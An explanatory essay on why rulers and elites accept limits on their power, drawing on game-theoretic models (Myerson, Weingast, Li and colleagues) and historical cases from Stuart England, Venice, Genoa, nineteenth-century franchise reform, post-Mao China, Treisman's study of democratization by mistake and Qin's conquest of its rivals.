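Someone who wants to rule needs supporters to help him win power, so he promises to reward them. Once he has beaten his rivals, he can save money by breaking those promises. If his supporters expect this, they won't fight for him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows that a leader can solve this commitment problem by letting his supporters judge him and remove him if he cheats them.

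### The leader and his captains

In Myerson's model, an island yields its ruler a yearly income. Challengers appear at random, and the ruler must defeat each one to stay in power. Both sides rely on captains, who bring troops. If the ruler has n captains and the challenger has m, the ruler wins with probability

**n^s / (n^s + m^s)**

where s measures how much a larger force helps. Each battle costs a captain c. If his side loses he gets nothing, and if it wins he expects regular pay for as long as his leader rules. He will fight only if the yearly pay is at least

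**c(ρ + λ) / p**

where p is the chance of winning, λ is the average number of challengers a year and ρ is the rate at which everyone discounts future income.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, the discount rate is 5 percent, a battle costs each captain 5, and s is 1.5. Suppose every rival has 30 captains. A leader who also has 30 wins half his battles and must pay each captain 2.5 a year, which takes 75 of his 90. His position is worth 100 to him in total, allowing for the risk of losing it.

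If the ruler pays nobody after his victory, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He will lose the next battle, but he still does much better by cheating. Captains who realize this will not fight for him.

Whether he can make a believable promise depends on what happens when he cheats one of them.

| Type of leader | If he cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
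|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only that captain leaves | 12.0 |
| With a weak court | All his captains desert him at the next challenge | 16.1 |
| With a strong court | He loses power at once | 38.1 |

An absolute leader's captains don't communicate with one another. He has some reason to pay them, because each one he loses lowers his chance of winning the next battle, but this makes his promise of pay credible only for a small force. Against rivals with 12 captains, he can credibly promise to pay at most 13. A leader with a strong court would choose about 31 captains, and on the eve of battle his prospects would be worth about 380, compared with 218 for the absolute leader.

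A weak court fails against 30 captains because its punishment comes too late, after the leader has kept everything for years. With a strong court, a leader who cheats gets nothing, so he prefers to pay and keep a position worth 100. Myerson proved that if s is above about 0.76, a leader without a strong court can't recruit anybody once his rivals have them. Competition for power therefore favours leaders whom their own supporters can remove.

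The courtiers have no reason to invent complaints, because a captain whose leader pays him has a position worth 10 between battles and would lose it if the leader fell.

The captains might demand more pay, however. Myerson considers the extreme case, an oligarchy whose members split the income equally. Each new member reduces the others' shares, so they keep the group small. In the example, the oligarchy has 18 captains who each receive 5 a year. Against a monarch with 30 captains, they would have only about a 32 percent chance of winning.

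A court does not necessarily protect anyone but its own members, because a leader can cheat people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Myerson suggests that a wider constitution binds the leader only if his supporters would take a violation as a sign that he might cheat them too. Myerson traces the beginnings of English common law, around 1160, to Henry II's need to assure the former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally.

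The theory explains why a leader accepts a court while he is seeking power better than it explains why he keeps the court once he rules. An established ruler can make his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together, as Stalin did. Myerson regards such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. But if supporters often misjudge leaders, competition for power won't reliably produce constrained leaders.

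### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Even supporters who can talk to one another have to react together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats limits on government as this kind of coordination problem among citizens. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts from a simple society with one sovereign and two citizens.

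Suppose a king rules two groups, A and B, and each gets 8 a year if he respects its rights. He can take 3 from either or both. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If he robs both, a group gets 5 if it gives in, 7 if both resist and 4 if it resists alone. Each should therefore resist if it thinks the chance of the other resisting is more than one in three. If each expects the other to give in, both give in, although they would do better by resisting together.

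The king gains more by robbing only A and giving B a third of what he takes. B then gets 9 a year, compared with 8 if he respected everyone's rights, so it has no immediate reason to defend A. Weingast argues that citizens find it hard to overcome such differences in their positions without some central point to coordinate on. B benefits from limits that protect both groups only if it expects the king to rob it in more than a quarter of years, which would bring its average below 8.

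*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how this happened in England. James II deprived his Whig opponents of their political rights, and between 1686 and 1688 he turned on his own supporters, who then joined the Whigs in removing him.

A public rule makes joint resistance easier because everyone can see when the ruler breaks it and knows that others can see it too. Public rules can also help officials inside a government resist together. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that a ruler needs administrators to carry out his orders, and that well-known human rights laws can help each administrator predict which orders the others will refuse. Resistance is most effective when it includes the ruler's own side. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, gives the example of the American election of 1800, which President John Adams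 lost because enough Federalist voters judged their own party's use of power illegitimate and voted against him.

### England after 1688

North and Weingast argue that limits made the English Crown stronger, because people became willing to lend to it. The early Stuart kings spent more than they received and forced wealthy subjects to lend them the difference. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, which the lenders got back only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

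A king had some reason to repay, since he might want to borrow again. But wars were frequent and expensive, and a king who was losing one might not be on the throne the next year. Such a king would care little about future loans just when he most wanted to keep the money. North and Weingast conclude that lenders needed institutions as well as the king's concern for his reputation.

After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes, audited spending and had to approve changes to the terms of loans. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement was self-enforcing. Parliament's side had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so the new king, William III, had to take the threat of removal seriously. In return for his cooperation, Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

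| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans around that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | No such loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

In the nine years to 1697, the debt rose from less than 3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) uses this case to argue that some limits increase a government's power, although too many can paralyse it.

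Parliament could have abused its new position as the Stuarts had abused theirs. North and Weingast think it didn't because the Crown, Parliament and the courts all had to cooperate before anyone could profit at public expense. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, was another obstacle because it handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payments at once if the government stopped paying it interest.

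### Did the settlement cause the borrowing?

Some historians reply that the important changes came earlier. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) reviews their case that Parliament already had legal control of all taxes by 1660 and that the Bill of Rights of 1689 mostly repeated old claims.

Cox argues that Parliament made its control effective after 1688 by granting taxes for short periods. It had given James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to end about 7 percent of the Crown's income under James and 69 percent under William. Tax receipts were double their pre-revolution average by 1695 and triple it by 1700.

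Absolute monarchs could borrow cheaply without accepting limits on their power, which is harder for North and Weingast to explain. The historian Stephan Epstein, whom Cox quotes, points out that France offered 5 percent in the early 1690s while the English Crown still paid 10. Cox argues that continental monarchs controlled their taxes and could raise them to repay a debt, while an English king couldn't do so without Parliament. The settlement therefore helped partly by uniting the borrower with the people who could raise the money.

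Interest rates also fell more slowly than a sudden gain in trust would suggest. Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (2006) found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than countries that protected property less. Rates had already been falling before the revolution. Sussman's *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* found that the rate paid by the Corporation of London, the city's government, dropped by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, and that most of this decline resembled Amsterdam's.

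Cox replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. Charging an unreliable king 30 percent gives him more reason to default, so a lender is safer lending him less, and for a shorter time. The amount borrowed is therefore the better measure, and England's long-term debt went from nothing before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715. The rate on that debt also fell, from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699.

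War increased the Crown's need to borrow, but it doesn't fully explain the rise in borrowing. In 1699 and 1700, after the war with France had ended, Parliament still authorised loans worth 46 percent of the Crown's income each year, compared with about 5 percent under James. The loan amounts are evidence of a real change after 1688, but the interest rates don't show that limited government was the main cause of cheap credit.

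Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about how the limits worked. Parliament could veto new borrowing but not a default, because if a tax raised too little to repay a loan, either the king or Parliament could cause a default by refusing to approve new taxes. Cox doesn't think the threat to dethrone the king mattered much. Removing a king was dangerous, and cutting off his money in the middle of a war could lose the war. Parliament gradually found a less risky punishment, forcing out the ministers who had advised him. A body that can remove a ruler may therefore influence him mainly through smaller penalties that it is more willing to use.

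Lenders may also have trusted Parliament because people like them sat in it. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) notes that some scholars think merchant oligarchies had the best access to credit in earlier centuries, and that North and Weingast themselves mentioned the commercial interests of the ruling Whigs. On this view, England's creditors resembled Myerson's courtiers, and their protection didn't necessarily extend to everyone else.

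### A court that keeps giving way

Checks that work at first may fail later. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models a politician who starts with almost no authority and ends up with all of it, although a court could stop her at any time.

In each period the ruler can claim more authority, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the court accepts a claim, later courts must accept anything up to that level. If it rejects one, her authority stays at its current level forever. The court wants her to have limited authority in normal times and more in emergencies.

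The court gives way because a rejection is final. If it lets a small claim pass, it loses very little and can still reject the next one. If it rejects the claim, nobody can give the ruler more power, even in a terrible war. The same reasoning applies the next time, so she can always find a claim small enough to succeed.

This result requires that nobody can take back authority once the court has granted it. It also requires some chance, however small, of an emergency so severe that the court would rather grant full authority permanently than do without it at that moment. The court is also the only check, with no help from a legislature or public opinion. Howell and colleagues show that a milder rule, under which a rejection bars only larger claims, doesn't stop the politician either. Elections help only if incumbents are likely enough to lose, because a politician then worries about what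 her opponent would do with the same powers.

The assumption that authority never shrinks is the easiest one for institutions to change. Parliament granted William customs duties for short terms, so his authority to collect them ended unless Parliament renewed it. A court or legislature that can grant emergency powers for a year doesn't have to choose between refusing them and granting them permanently.

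### A council that votes against its own members

*Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2022) studies a king's council whose members fight over the throne. Anyone who fights risks everything. The winner can then propose to expel some members and seize their property, and the council votes. Only the members he names vote against him, because the others lose nothing. If it takes five votes to block the proposal, he names four members and the proposal passes.

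Staying out of the fight therefore doesn't protect a member, while winning it means he can rob others. Li and colleagues proved that under any rule except unanimity, all the members fight for the throne in every period if they value future income highly enough. Under unanimity, each member can veto his own persecution, so the ruler cannot rob the others and nobody fights for the throne.

How much the voting rule matters depends on how patient the members are. Suppose a council has a king and nine other members, all equally likely to win a fight, and a king can sell what he seizes for half its value. If five votes can block him, constant fighting is an equilibrium once the discount factor δ is above about 0.78. If two votes can block him, δ must be above about 0.993. A rule close to unanimity may therefore be almost as safe as unanimity in practice.

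Members can also vote away a good rule. If the king decides which constitutional changes to propose, he proposes dictatorship. The council approves it because every member already expects to fight for the throne, and dictatorship makes the throne a bigger prize. If an ordinary member decides what to propose, the council moves to unanimity and stays there. A court that reviews persecutions can keep the peace without unanimity, but only if the judges would suffer from an attack on the council's members and can't join the council later.

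Li and colleagues assume that the king can't promise to spare anyone and that members don't respond to how he treated others in the past. This rules out the defence that Myerson and Weingast rely on, in which people treat an attack on one of them as a threat to all. Agent 3 in the previous section's trio protected agent 5 for a similar reason, since agent 3 would have been the next victim. The model is good evidence that a majority vote alone protects nobody, but it is weaker evidence that only unanimity can protect members, because it leaves out this defence.

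### What the ruler has to need

In England and in the models where limits hold, the ruler needs something that other people can refuse to give him. Myerson's leader needs captains, and William needed taxes. In Howell and colleagues' model, the court instead depends on the executive, because it fears facing an emergency without a strong one. The king in Li and colleagues' council needs only votes, and the members he spares provide them without demanding anything in return.

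People a ruler needs can lose their protection if he finds a replacement. North and Weingast report that medieval kings mostly repaid their debts but tended to repudiate them when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. Myerson's captains face the same danger. A leader who could freely recruit new captains would have no reason to pay the old ones, so the court must also control whom he recruits.

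Force can free a ruler from this dependence if the people who wield it stay loyal. North and Weingast write that the Crown nearly won its struggle with Parliament, and that a standing army would probably have changed the outcome. James II did have an army, but several of its leading officers went over to William when he landed in 1688. A ruler whose army couldn't desert, or who didn't need one, would have had much less reason to accept Parliament's terms.

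## When have elites accepted limits on their power, and when did the limits fail?

English kings accepted limits after 1688 because they needed money that Parliament could withhold. In medieval Italy, nineteenth-century Europe and China after Mao, powerful people accepted limits for other reasons, and several of those limits later failed.

| Limit | Who could have taken or kept more power | What they gained by restraint | Who could punish them | How long it lasted |
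|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice: checks on the doge | The doge and his family | A secure office and a share in trade | Rich merchants | 1032–1797 |
| Venice: a council open to new families | The greatest merchant families | Peace with the newly rich | The newly rich, by revolt | 1172–1297 |
| Genoa: a hired outside magistrate | Two armed clans | Growing trade | The magistrate and the other clan together | 1194–1339 |
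| Britain: a wider electorate | Landowners and rich townspeople | Social peace, better-run cities | Protesters, then voters | 1832 to the present |
| China: collective leadership | The Communist Party's top leader | Safety from purges | Party elders and rival factions | About 1980–2018 |

### Venice: merchants restrain the doge, then shut out their rivals

Venice elected its ruler, the doge, but Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and most belonged to one of three dynasties.

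They argue that trade ended this pattern. In the 960s Byzantium regained control of the eastern Mediterranean, which opened its shipping routes to Christian merchants, and many Venetians grew rich. Endorsing the doge's documents was a mark of social standing. The number of people who did so rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982, and more than half of the names came from families new to the records. These merchants could challenge a doge only by acting together. In 1032, after a revolt against the ruling dynasty, a silk merchant named Domenico Flabanico became doge. From then on a doge could not appoint his successor and had to obey the decisions of two judges.

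In principle, doges had always been elected and answerable to judges, but now the merchants could make them comply. In 1172 a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after his fleet failed to free thousands of Venetians whom the Byzantine emperor was holding for ransom. The leading merchants then set up a parliament, the Great Council, and made each new doge swear to a growing list of things he would not do. By 1192 the doge could do almost nothing without his councillors' approval. In *Constraining Elites*, Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue that such oaths, together with term limits, complicated elections and the dispersion of power, made the Venetian constitution self-enforcing.

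Venice's merchants had much less reason to limit their own power. Of the 162 families with seats in the Great Council in the early 1260s, 47 had lost them by the mid-1290s, and 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats. In 1297 the council made it easy for recent members to return and hard for anyone else to enter. By 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members.

Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model that compares the strength of the people who gain from closing the council with the strength of those who lose. Suppose one council member is worth three outsiders in a fight, because the members control the city's forces. If 60 percent of the population is too poor to hope for a seat, closing the council harms only the people in the middle. The members can safely close it once they make up 10 percent of the population, because the 30 percent in the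 middle can't defeat them. Barring outsiders from the best overseas trade also harms the poor, so the members must make up at least 25 percent of the population to do that safely. They can reach this size by admitting their most dangerous rivals.

The council first grew from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families in it in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Over the following years, the nobles barred everyone else from running the state's merchant galleys, and a law of 1324 banned merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth.

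Surviving contracts for trading partnerships suggest that the restrictions worked, though commoners' participation probably fell less steeply than the totals imply. Commoners took part in 51 percent of the partnerships between 1241 and 1261, 27 percent between 1310 and 1323, and only one of 34 after that. But all 34 contracts come from a single notary, and commoners had taken part in only 16 percent of his earlier ones.

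Conspirators tried to overthrow the new order in 1300, 1310 and 1328, although some historians attribute these plots to personal or family quarrels. The nobles responded by creating the Council of Ten, a secretive body with its own police. In 1355 it quickly defeated a doge who tried to overthrow the Great Council. The limits on the doge lasted because the people who benefited from them stayed strong. The Great Council's openness to new families lasted only 125 years, because its most powerful members could end it once they had bought off or outmatched those who would resist.

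### Genoa hires an outsider

Genoa had two clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, with enough ships and soldiers to fight for control of the city. From about 1099, elected consuls coordinated them. The economist Avner Greif, in *Building a State*, argues that the clans kept the peace for half a century by deterring each other, and that this held back the city's trade. Genoa could earn more by winning trading privileges in foreign ports, but each new privilege gave the clans more to gain by seizing the city. Both clans would have had to spend more on defence against each other, so they passed up privileges that would have been profitable for the city as a whole.

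Pisa had at most 60 percent of Genoa's population, but by 1154 it had privileges from Spain to Byzantium, while Genoa had far fewer. A single clan dominated Pisa, so new wealth there didn't upset a balance between rivals.

A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, but the timing of events in Genoa also supports Greif's argument. In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa led an army into Italy. This made seizing Genoa less attractive to either clan, because the winner would have had to face him, and the two clans cooperated to win privileges around the Mediterranean. In 1164 a civil war in Germany removed the threat, and the clans then went to war for control of Genoa, which had become much richer.

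They fought on and off for thirty years. In 1194 another emperor wanted Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily, and the Carmadino refused to take part unless the city changed how it was governed. The emperor's agent proposed a podestà, an outsider who would govern, usually for a year. When the first one died during the campaign, the Genoese kept the office but chose his successor themselves.

The podestà brought soldiers, but fewer than either clan had. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and he has 4. If one clan attacks, he and the other clan can field 14 against 10. He is too weak to rule alone, and he has little reason to sell his help to the attacker, because a victorious clan with a strength of 10 could refuse to pay him. The clan under attack must also fight, because he will help only if it does. If he had a strength of 12, a clan could bribe him, because he could force it to pay.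 If one clan grew to 15, he and the other clan could no longer stop it.

Genoa's rules kept the podestà, its hired governor, from taking sides. He and his close relatives could not marry, trade or buy property in the city. When his term ended, auditors examined his conduct for fifteen days, and then he had to leave and stay away for several years. The city paid him well, and a good reputation could win him a post elsewhere.

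No podestà tried to seize power. Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 percent a year between 1191 and 1214, about twice as fast as in the previous three decades. Other historians credit the podestà's administrative skill or his soldiers. Greif replies that the gains from cooperation had not prevented the earlier civil wars, and that a man strong enough to impose peace by himself could have become a dictator. These are good objections, but nobody knows exactly how strong the podestà was, so Greif can show that the city's rules fit his theory but not that the balance of forces did.

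Genoa's podestà system relied on the clans staying roughly equal and gave them no reason to disarm. They kept fortifying their houses and teaching their sons to take revenge. Trade made control of the city more valuable, and newly rich families formed armed factions of their own. After 1339 the podestà could no longer keep order, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next 200 years.

### Why did elites extend the vote?

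The people who limited power in Venice and Genoa already had money or soldiers, but in the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to people who had little of either.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to solve a commitment problem. The poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, for example during an economic crisis. The elite can offer them money then, but has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote lets them secure future payments themselves.

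Suppose the poor get 2 a year, the elite can raise this to 5, and a revolution would leave the poor with 4. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of four, the elite will pay them 5 in those years and leave them with 2 in the others, an average of 2.75. Unless the poor care little about the future (a discount factor below about 0.44), they will revolt at the first opportunity. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, if the poor can use it to secure, say, 4.5 every year. But if the poor could threaten revolution in three years out of four, they would average 4.25 without the vote, and the elite wouldn't need to offer it. In this example, an occasional threat of revolution therefore gives the elite more reason to extend the vote than a frequent one.

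Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the paper's first formal proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction. The exact conditions of the model are therefore less settled than its main idea.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that most members of an elite may want a larger electorate even if nobody threatens them. Suppose 100 rich people can vote and the government has 100 to spend. Politicians can give all the money to 30 wavering voters as favours, or build sewers worth 0.8 to every resident. The sewers are worth only 80 to the electorate, so politicians hand out favours. If another 900 people get the vote, the sewers are worth 800, and politicians build them. The 70 rich voters who used to get nothing are now better off, so a majority of the elite supports the reform.

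Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that money should flow from rich to poor after a reform, while Lizzeri and Persico's implies more spending on things that benefit everyone. In Britain, poor relief was 2 percent of national output in 1820 and less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, largely because of sewers, clean water and paved roads. Rich townspeople wanted these too, since cholera also reached their neighbourhoods.

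This supports Lizzeri and Persico, but less strongly than it first appears. The 1832 reform gave the vote mainly to the middle class, so it unsurprisingly didn't increase payments to the poor. Urban workers got the vote in 1867 and farm labourers in 1884. Parliament legalised strikes after the 1867 reform, and payments to the poor rose after the 1890s.

The timing of reforms favours the threat theory. A simple link between unrest and reform could mislead, because a government that is about to reform may encourage protest, so Aidt and Jensen measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Their *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) found strong support for the theory in Europe between 1820 and 1938. For example, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany, according to Democratic Audit's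 *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit also notes that many large demonstrations achieved no obvious reform. News of a revolution abroad may spread democratic ideas as well as fear.

Individual reforms often had several motives. In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) found that rural demonstrations had alarmed some members of the British parliament before the 1884 reform, and that a leading Liberal expected the new voters to give his party a majority. Lizzeri and Persico say that their explanation can operate alongside a threat of revolution. The evidence fits the view that unrest affected when elites acted, while the benefits to part of the elite made reform easier to accept and shaped what governments did afterwards.

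### China's collective leadership

Mao Zedong turned on many of his senior colleagues in the decade before he died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping, whom he had purged twice, became the most powerful of the survivors. In 1980 Deng criticised the concentration of power in one person and holding office for life, and the 1982 constitution limited China's president to two consecutive terms.

China's presidency carries little power. A leader's authority comes from heading the Communist Party and the commission that controls the army, and the constitution set no term limit for either post. Leaders relied on customs to limit power instead. The party's top committee divided the main policy areas among its members and tried to decide by consensus, and senior officials retired at set ages. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002, and Hu Jintao in 2012. In return for restraint, officials got some protection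 from purges like those they had suffered under Mao.

Much of this depended on the party elders, veterans of the revolution who had personal ties to the generals and kept their influence after they retired. They could punish a leader who went too far, but nobody could make them follow the rules. They forced out two party leaders, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Deng had the final say for years without holding the top party post, and he chose both Jiang and Hu Jintao as future party leaders.

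By 2018 Deng and nearly all the other powerful elders were dead. Xi Jinping, who took over the party in 2012, was its first leader since the 1980s whom Deng hadn't chosen. Xi's anti-corruption campaign removed potential rivals as well as corrupt officials. It put Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the party's top committee, in prison, although former members had previously been safe from prosecution for corruption. It also brought down two of the army's most senior retired generals and, in 2017, Sun Zhengcai, whom many observers had considered a possible successor. Meanwhile, Xi reorganised the army's command.

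In March 2018 China's legislature removed the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader. By the time of the vote, most of the people who could have enforced the limit had died or lost power, so the change was more a result of Xi's dominance than its cause. The party keeps its deliberations secret, so it is hard to know why his colleagues went along with each step. They may have feared him, or they may have wanted a stronger leader to deal with corruption and factions.

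### Democracy by mistake

The theories about the vote assume that elites knew what they were doing. Treisman tested this assumption on transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2015. Scholars disagree about what counts as a transition, so he used eight definitions. Some required a large rise on a scale of democracy, some required crossing a threshold, such as holding competitive elections, and others required both. These definitions produced 316 episodes, and he dropped 46 of them that didn't match any identifiable reform.

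For each of the other 270, Treisman wrote a summary from histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources. He then rated how well the evidence fitted each of five theories that explain democracy as a deliberate choice, including those of Acemoglu and Robinson and of Lizzeri and Persico, on a five-point scale. He also assessed whether the ruler or his allies had made any of ten kinds of mistake that helped to bring democracy about. He counted an action as a mistake if another feasible action had a better expected result.

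| How democracy came about | Average share of episodes | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|
| After at least one probable mistake | 74% | 67–85% |
| By deliberate choice, with no probable mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
| After an overthrow the ruler couldn't have avoided | 3% | 1–6% |

The most common mistake was alienating the army or security services, which happened in 26 percent of episodes. Rulers also mishandled elections and used violence that backfired, each in 22 percent. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet called a referendum he was certain he would win, and lost it. In 1848 the French prime minister begged King Louis-Philippe to extend the vote to another 50,000 or 100,000 people. The king replied, "I cannot part with my majority", and soon lost his throne.

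In 29 percent of episodes, at least one of the five theories probably fitted, and in about two thirds of those the ruler had also blundered. Mass unrest preceded 75 to 84 percent of transitions, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, but only 4 to 6 percent matched the rest of their theory. Often the protesters overthrew the ruler before he could offer them anything, or their demands were unrelated to redistribution. Lizzeri and Persico's theory fitted only 1 to 2 percent, although they proposed it to explain extensions of the vote, not every kind of transition.

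Hindsight may have raised the number of mistakes, because anyone who knows that a ruler fell can usually find something he should have done differently. Treisman tried to guard against this by explaining each judgement and marking doubtful cases as unclear. A research assistant coded 14 of the episodes separately and also found mistakes in 12 of them, but the assistant used the same sources and knew how each episode ended. More reassuringly, half of all episodes contained at least two probable mistakes, so critics would have to reject many individual judgements to overturn the result.

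### What mistakes do to rational explanations

Treisman counts sensible decisions based on wrong information as mistakes, along with irrational ones. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he thought Britain almost certainly wouldn't fight. His error, misjudging a rival's willingness to fight, is one of Fearon's explanations for war between rational states. Treisman says game theory remains useful because nobody can identify a mistake without first working out the best choice.

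The finding is a bigger problem for a common use of these models, which is to infer that a ruler who ended up sharing power must have preferred to share it. Suppose a dictator values keeping full power at 1, an agreed share at 0.5 and defeat at 0. He thinks a referendum gives him a 90 percent chance of keeping power, but the true chance is 40 percent. He calls the referendum, loses and hands over to an elected government. He lost power because he overestimated his chance of winning, but an observer who sees only the outcome might conclude that he preferred democracy. A ruler with the same goals who knew the true chance would have negotiated for the share.

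Better judgement can also help rulers avoid limits on their power. Many of the rulers in Treisman's study could have kept full power for longer if they had treated their officers better or cancelled an election. To the extent that limits have come from such mistakes, the historical record gives less reason to expect limits under a ruler who seldom makes mistakes.

A political order that begins with a mistake can still last. Among democracies that never slipped back, 77 percent began with a mistake, slightly more than the average for all episodes of democratization. Whether a limit survives depends on who can enforce it, and those people may have had no part in creating it.

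### The cases that are missing

Treisman studied only rulers who lost power, so his figures can't show how much mistakes increase the risk of losing it. If 74 percent of the dictators who kept power had made equally serious mistakes, mistakes wouldn't explain who lost it. He acknowledges this limitation and makes no general causal claim. His sample also leaves out rulers who avoided a large concession by making a small one in time, and deliberate choice may work best in those cases. It also doesn't cover limits within a narrow elite, such as those in Venice, Genoa and China after Mao.

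Studies of famous constitutions have the opposite bias. Venice and England attract attention because their limits lasted, and historians can easily credit that to whatever rules they happened to have. Suppose 100 cities adopt a council that can overrule the ruler, and it survives in 10 of them. A historian who studies only those 10 may conclude that councils work, although the other 90 failed.

Pisa introduced a podestà in 1190, four years before Genoa, but within a decade the city's dominant clan controlled the office. Ottoman reformers who wanted to curb corruption obtained a constitution and a parliament in 1876, but the sultan dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution in early 1878. A fair test of any theory about restraint would have to include every ruler who faced a demand for limits, including those who refused and those who agreed but later went back on it.

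## Do states stop a rival from becoming dominant, and do dominant states restrain themselves?

A similar bias affects what scholars believe about states. They built balance-of-power theory largely on the history of modern Europe, where Habsburg, French and German rulers all tried to dominate the continent and failed. The theory holds that when one state threatens to dominate, the others arm or form alliances to stop it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz claimed that this happens wherever states want to survive and have no government above them. If he was right, an ambitious state has good reason to restrain itself, because trying to dominate will unite the others against it.

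### Eight tests outside modern Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight systems of states covering more than 2,000 years. They include the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas around the time of European conquest, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains how the team classified these systems. A system was balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and hierarchical if one state had political and military control over most of it, even if some neighbours stayed independent. Rome therefore counts as dominant, although it never ruled the Parthians. A state could also dominate others by controlling their foreign policy without annexing them.

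The team also looked at how the other states behaved, because a state might become dominant despite strong resistance. An alliance counted as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state that could dominate the whole system. A small kingdom that joined the strongest power to defeat a local enemy was bandwagoning, the political science term for the opposite of balancing. Copying the strongest state's weapons or methods of government also counted as balancing.

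Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight cases and found no general tendency towards balance. Some threatened states did resist, and the Greek cities kept Persia out with help from the sea between them. But in case after case one state came to dominate, and balance-of-power theory leaves out the factors that best explained why some systems stayed balanced and others didn't. Eight cases are enough to refute a universal law, but too few to estimate how often a state that seeks dominance will succeed.

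Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and also concluded that balance isn't the normal condition of international politics. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he allows that a weaker version of the theory might survive, in which states feel pressure to resist a rising power but aren't guaranteed to succeed.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

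China before 221 BCE is the clearest case of states failing to stop a rival from becoming dominant. Hui points out in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) that for three centuries it looked much like Europe. Five states tried to dominate the others between 656 and 284 BCE and failed, several because alliances stopped them. Qin, on the western edge, was weaker than the other great powers and mostly defended itself.

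In 356 BCE Qin began reforming its government, economy and army. It removed the nobility from government and appointed officials by merit, down to the village level. It gave land to every registered man and taxed away almost everything above subsistence. It also conscripted the whole male population, rewarding soldiers for victories and punishing desertion with torture or death. None of these measures was entirely new, but Qin applied them more thoroughly than its rivals did.

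| | 656–357 BCE | 356–221 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving great powers | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

The reforms mattered partly because they let Qin use what it conquered. Suppose a state with 20 units of strength faces rivals with a combined 80. In each war it loses 1 unit and captures land that gave its previous owner 3. If its officials can put 60 percent of that to use, it gains a net 0.8 per war, and after ten wars it has 28 units against its rivals' 50. If they can use only 20 percent, it loses a net 0.4 per war and ends up with 16. Qin turned captured land into new prefectures and counties, and it took nearby territory first, so each conquest became a base for the next.

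Qin's rivals knew that they could unite, and statesmen argued for an alliance from the 330s BCE. But Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and faced only eight allied responses. It defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Of the period's 95 wars, 27 were among the six states that Qin eventually conquered.

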